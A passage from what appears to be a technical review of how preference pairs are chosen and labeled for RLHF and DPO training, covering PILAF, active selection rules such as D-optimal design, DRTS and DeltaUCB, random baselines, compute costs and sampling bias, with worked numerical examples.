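PILAF had the highest score in both settings. In the iterative setting, it matched the other methods' final scores with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels. In the online setting, pairing two ordinary samples scored almost as high but let the model drift further. Generating a pair with PILAF takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because half of its outputs require running both models. Best-and-worst-of-eight takes four times as much as ordinary sampling.

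Pairing the current model directly with the reference gave the lowest score both times, but this method also used a modified loss, so the low scores may not be due to the pairing alone. The best-and-worst-of-eight pairs also differ slightly from those Pukdee and colleagues studied, because the two candidates were selected using the language model's own DPO scores and the judge only decided which was better.

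The same reward model labeled the pairs and graded the results in these experiments, and nobody asked people which final outputs they preferred. Anthropic's equal-sized comparison is more direct evidence for a developer who trains a separate reward model, because it used human labels throughout. It supports mixing pairs from newer models with older pairs, but it didn't test whether the two outputs in a pair should come from the same model.

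## Does choosing pairs actively save labels?

Active selection means choosing the next pair to label by how informative its label is expected to be. It can save labels, but not reliably. The largest reported saving is for language models trained directly on comparisons with DPO. For reward models the savings are smaller, and in several tests random pairs worked just as well.

### The active loop

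Suppose a developer has 20,000 unlabeled pairs but can pay for only 2,000 labels. Instead of drawing 2,000 pairs at random, the developer can work in rounds:

1. Label a small random batch, and fit a reward model along with an estimate of how uncertain its scores are.
2. Rate each unlabeled pair by how useful its label would be.
3. Have the judge label the pairs with the highest ratings.
4. Refit the reward model on all the labels so far and return to step 2.

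In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, each round started with ten answers to each of 500 prompts, giving 22,500 pairs. A random 20,000 of these formed the pool, and the judge labeled between 125 and 1,000 pairs from it. The reward model was a small network that took as input fixed numerical features of each text, which a language model had computed beforehand. Refitting it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

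### Disagreement within an ensemble

One way to rate pairs is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on its own random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they planned to show people, had each model predict the winner of every pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

If the three models give the first clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, the variance is 0.107. If all three give it a 50% chance, the variance is zero, so the rule skips the pair, which is probably a tie.

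The rule did not consistently beat picking pairs at random. In tests with 700 simulated labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, it made performance worse in some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called it "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to estimate how useful each label would be. Three models give only a rough measure of uncertainty, and they can all make the same mistake.

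### D-optimal design

An ensemble rates each pair separately, so it may fill a batch with near-copies of one useful pair. D-optimal design, which comes from the statistics of planning experiments, rates the batch as a whole. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and $p_i$ the predicted chance that the first one wins. The information in a batch is the matrix

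$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top.$$

D-optimal design picks the batch that maximizes the determinant of $M$, because a larger determinant leaves a smaller region of plausible feature weights after labeling.

Suppose an answer's score depends on two features, length and clarity, and the current estimate gives length a weight of 0 and clarity a weight of 1.4. There is money for two of these three pairs:

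| Pair | Difference in length | Difference in clarity | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 53% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 0.16 |

For two pairs with feature differences $(a_1, a_2)$ and $(b_1, b_2)$, the determinant is

$$p_1(1-p_1)\;p_2(1-p_2)\;(a_1b_2-a_2b_1)^2.$$

Pairs 1 and 2 have the least predictable verdicts, but both mostly test length, so their determinant is only 0.0006. Pairs 1 and 3 test one feature each, and their determinant is 0.04, about 64 times as large. This makes the region of plausible weights about an eighth of the size it is with pairs 1 and 2.

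Checking every possible batch of 125 from 20,000 pairs is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues rank each pair by how much the determinant for the whole pool would fall if that pair counted slightly less. This is fast, but it no longer fully prevents choosing two nearly identical pairs. They apply the method to the reward model's last-layer features, whose weighted sum is the score.

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, answers from three language models, and open reward models as judges. Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which also counted the information in earlier labels, ranked answers more accurately and picked better ones out of 500 than six alternatives. Their results also varied less between runs, and improved with small batches and frequent refitting.

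### Leaving out pairs whose order is already clear

D-optimal design can waste labels when the goal is to predict which answer wins. Suppose one pair has an estimated margin of 3, give or take 2, and another has a margin of 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first margin is more uncertain, but it is almost certainly positive, so a label would not change the predicted winner. A label on the second pair could change the prediction, because that margin could be positive or negative.

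*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proposes a simple rule that takes this into account. Each pair's score is the uncertainty around its estimated margin minus the size of that margin, and the judge labels the pair with the highest score. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the judge labels the second.

Earlier theory offered only worst-case guarantees. Scheid and colleagues' *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) is one example. In this line of work the error typically shrinks like $d/\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of labels, however easy the problem turns out to be. The newer guarantee, for a more elaborate algorithm built on the same idea, depends on the actual difficulty:

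$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_x \frac{x^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}x}{(x^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the labels that each pair gets, $H(\lambda)$ is the information matrix for that allocation, and $\theta^*$ holds the true feature weights. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's margin remains, and the denominator is the square of its true margin. The hardest pair therefore has a small margin that is difficult to estimate from the other labels. If margins are bounded, no method can improve on this main term by more than logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest margin.

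In one example from the paper, each of $d$ pairs tests a different feature, and every pair has a margin of 1 except one, which has a margin of $\epsilon$. A rule that only reduces uncertainty spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ of them. The new rule drops each pair once its order is clear and needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But half of those 200 labels go to the nearly tied pair, where getting the order wrong matters little.

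In tests on Anthropic's data, the researchers fitted each reward model as a weighted sum of features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, labeled 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The new rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the pairs predicted to be closest started slowly and caught up. The new rule also did better on average when the reward models were used to choose among eight answers, but some confidence intervals for its advantage included zero.

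### Bandit rules

When each prompt has many candidates, a rule from dueling bandits can also be used to pick which two to compare. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, choose the prompt with the most uncertain pair of candidates. They then take the candidate with the highest predicted score and pair it with whichever other candidate scores highest after a bonus for uncertainty is added. Thompson sampling can replace the bonus.

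If verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the best candidate and the one the trained model would choose shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, even for the worst prompt, where $T$ is the number of labels. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many labels. But a rule designed to find the best candidate tends to pair good answers with each other, and those pairs may be poor training data.

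### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote one answer to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, an ensemble of 20 small networks estimated every answer's score and its uncertainty, and a selection rule used these estimates to pick two answers. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters then judged the pair by scoring each answer separately on four criteria, and the answer with the higher average won. They refitted the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

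The researchers compared nine rules. Four ignore the estimated scores:

- *Random* picks any two answers.
- *Best of four* judges four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others.
- *Best and worst* judges all 30.
- *Fixed models* always prefers the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, with no judge at all.

Three of the methods are bandit rules for choosing pairs. *InfoMax* picks the pair for which the chance of one answer beating the other is most uncertain. *Double Thompson sampling* pairs the winners of two random draws. *MaxMinLCB* picks the answer with the highest guaranteed chance of beating its toughest rival, and pairs it with that rival.

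The last two rules are new and favor pairs with large gaps in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a plausible score for each answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. If A scores 3 ± 0.5, B scores 1 ± 0.2 and C scores 1.5 ± 1.5, A could beat B by at most 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.7 points and C by at most 3.5 − 0 = 3.5 points, so DeltaUCB compares A with C.

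The researchers trained two models on each set of pairs. They tested the first, a reward model, on RewardBench 2, and the second, a language model trained with DPO, on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Gains are in percentage points over that model, and the quality gap is on the judge's five-point scale.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average quality gap | Gain with DPO | Reward-model gain |
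|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst | 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Fixed models | 0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules beat 60,000 random ones, using at most a sixth of the labels. DRTS beat random pairs on all four tests, though more than half of its advantage came from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, which saves about a third of the labels.

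Even that saving is doubtful. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two new rules with five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 from random pairs. Luck may have raised the original figures, because they had tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the best, while random selection had no such settings to tune. But across this set of prompts and three others, the new rules beat random pairs in seven of eight comparisons, by about three points on average. The DPO gains held up much better, at 11.4 and 10.1 points across the five seeds.

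### Why a large gap can teach more than a near-tie

Fisher information is highest for a near-tie when the unknown is the margin of that one pair. A reward model has to learn something else, which is how much each feature matters. Suppose the score depends on one feature with weight $w$, and two answers differ by $x$ in that feature. The margin is $d = wx$, and the information about $w$ is

$$x^2\,p(1-p) = \frac{d^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}.$$

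With $w$ set to 1, this gives:

| Margin | Chance that the better answer wins | Information about the margin | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

With a single feature, the most informative pair has a margin of about 2.4. Pairs on either side of that are less informative, because the answers are too similar or the verdict is too predictable. With several features, a near-tie can still be very informative if the answers differ a lot but their strengths cancel out, as when one is clearer and the other more complete. D-optimal design searches for such pairs.

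Judges also make fewer mistakes on pairs with a large gap in quality. DPO pushes the model away from rejected answers, and the ones that double Thompson sampling supplied scored 4.6 out of 5 on average, so the model was learning to avoid good answers.

However, a large gap doesn't guarantee a good reward model. Always pairing the same two Qwen models gave a larger average gap than random selection but a far worse reward model, probably because the pairs were too similar. InfoMax produced a good reward model despite a small gap. Shen and colleagues also found that D-optimal design beat a rule that picks the pairs with the largest predicted differences. For reward models, the variety of the pairs may matter more than the size of the gap.

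### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result. It studies online DPO, in which a language model keeps generating new answers and training on labels for them. The active rule first picks the prompts whose answers are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's own scores. The tests covered helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters, several judges and three random seeds.

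In 17 of 27 settings, random pairs gave a higher average win rate over the starting model than actively chosen pairs did. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on general instructions, with the same judge labeling the pairs and grading the results.

| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

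With GPT-5 as judge, active selection left the model no better than before training.

Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse. On harmlessness prompts with a weak reward model as judge, random pairs lowered a small Gemma model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 12.4 points, mostly because some runs failed badly, while active selection lowered it by only 0.4. But with the same judge on general instructions, active selection made a Llama model collapse, with an average loss of 9.4 points, while random pairs produced a small gain.

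Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already such good training material that choosing among them adds little. That would fit with the success of ActiveUltraFeedback, where the answers came from 30 very different models. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted that pool to the 15 largest models, performance with DRTS fell substantially. The two selection rules also differ. A large difference in DPO's own scores means that the model already rates one answer well above the other, so training on the pair changes very little if the label agrees.

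Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and did not train separate reward models, so their result doesn't rule out that active selection could save labels in other settings. It does show that every test of active selection should include random pairs as a baseline.

### Costs outside the label count

Counting labels leaves out the compute used to generate answers that are never labeled. ActiveUltraFeedback generates 30 answers per prompt and uses two. Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU hours for generating all the answers, 600 for judging them and 32 for the selection loop. In real use, the judge would score only the selected answers, which would take about 40 GPU hours. With random selection, one could pick two models in advance and generate only their answers.

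| GPU hours | Random, 60,000 prompts | DRTS, 60,000 prompts | DRTS, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 40 | 600 | 100 |
| Judging | 40 | 40 | 7 |
| Selecting pairs | 0 | 32 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 672 | 112 |

When a model supplies the labels, active selection can take more compute than random selection, even with a sixth of the labels. But if human judges spend two minutes on each comparison, 50,000 fewer labels save about 1,700 hours of work for about 70 extra GPU hours. A smaller pool of models also helps, since the five largest and five smallest together did nearly as well as all 30.

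Oh and colleagues found that one cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 9 seconds with random pairs and 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long. Active selection may also rely on labels collected earlier. The ensemble in ActiveUltraFeedback used features from a Skywork reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences. A developer in a specialized field may have no such model to start from.

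Labels chosen for one purpose may also be less useful for another. The pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback did help train a different model from the one whose features guided their selection. But the advantage of DRTS over random pairs shrank from 8.1 points with DPO to 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, two other methods of training on comparisons. The SimPO difference is no larger than the typical variation between runs. Changing the training method improved results more than changing the pairs did. Random pairs with SimPO gained 16.6 points, more than any choice of pairs achieved with DPO, although this required a large dataset.

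### How adaptive choice can bias later estimates

Actively chosen pairs are a biased sample. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of 900 easy pairs and 55% of 100 hard ones, so its true accuracy is 91%. If active selection labels 100 of each, the measured accuracy is 75%. Uneven sampling also shifts the estimated scores when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

Using earlier verdicts to decide what to label next can also subtly bias the win rates. Suppose answers A and B are equally good and each verdict is fair. If A wins the first comparison, the developer moves on, and if it loses, the developer asks once more. A's recorded win rate is then 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time. The average is 62.5% rather than 50% because the stopping rule favors A.

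The usual confidence intervals assume that the choice of pairs didn't depend on the labels used to fit the model. The algorithm with the guarantee in *Towards Optimality* therefore ends by relabeling all the pairs from its main rounds and fitting the final reward model only to the new labels. This roughly doubles the number of labels, and it works only if the judge's second verdict is independent of the first.

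Weighting is a cheaper correction. In the accuracy example, each easy pair had one chance in nine of selection and each hard pair was certain to be chosen. Counting each easy pair nine times restores the true figure:

$$\frac{900\times 0.95+100\times 0.55}{1{,}000}=0.91.$$

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, use this idea to learn which language model answers each kind of prompt best. They select pairs of models at random, with probabilities proportional to the estimated $p(1-p)$, so close matches come up more often. They divide the difference between each verdict and its predicted value by the probability of choosing that pair. If a pair had a 2% chance of selection, the difference is multiplied by 50, which makes up for the similar pairs left out. In their experiments, this found the best models with fewer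 comparisons than uniform sampling.

The correction requires every pair to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Rules that always take the highest-rated pairs, such as DeltaUCB, don't meet this condition. A developer who uses such a rule can instead set aside a random sample of pairs, label them, and use them to measure accuracy.
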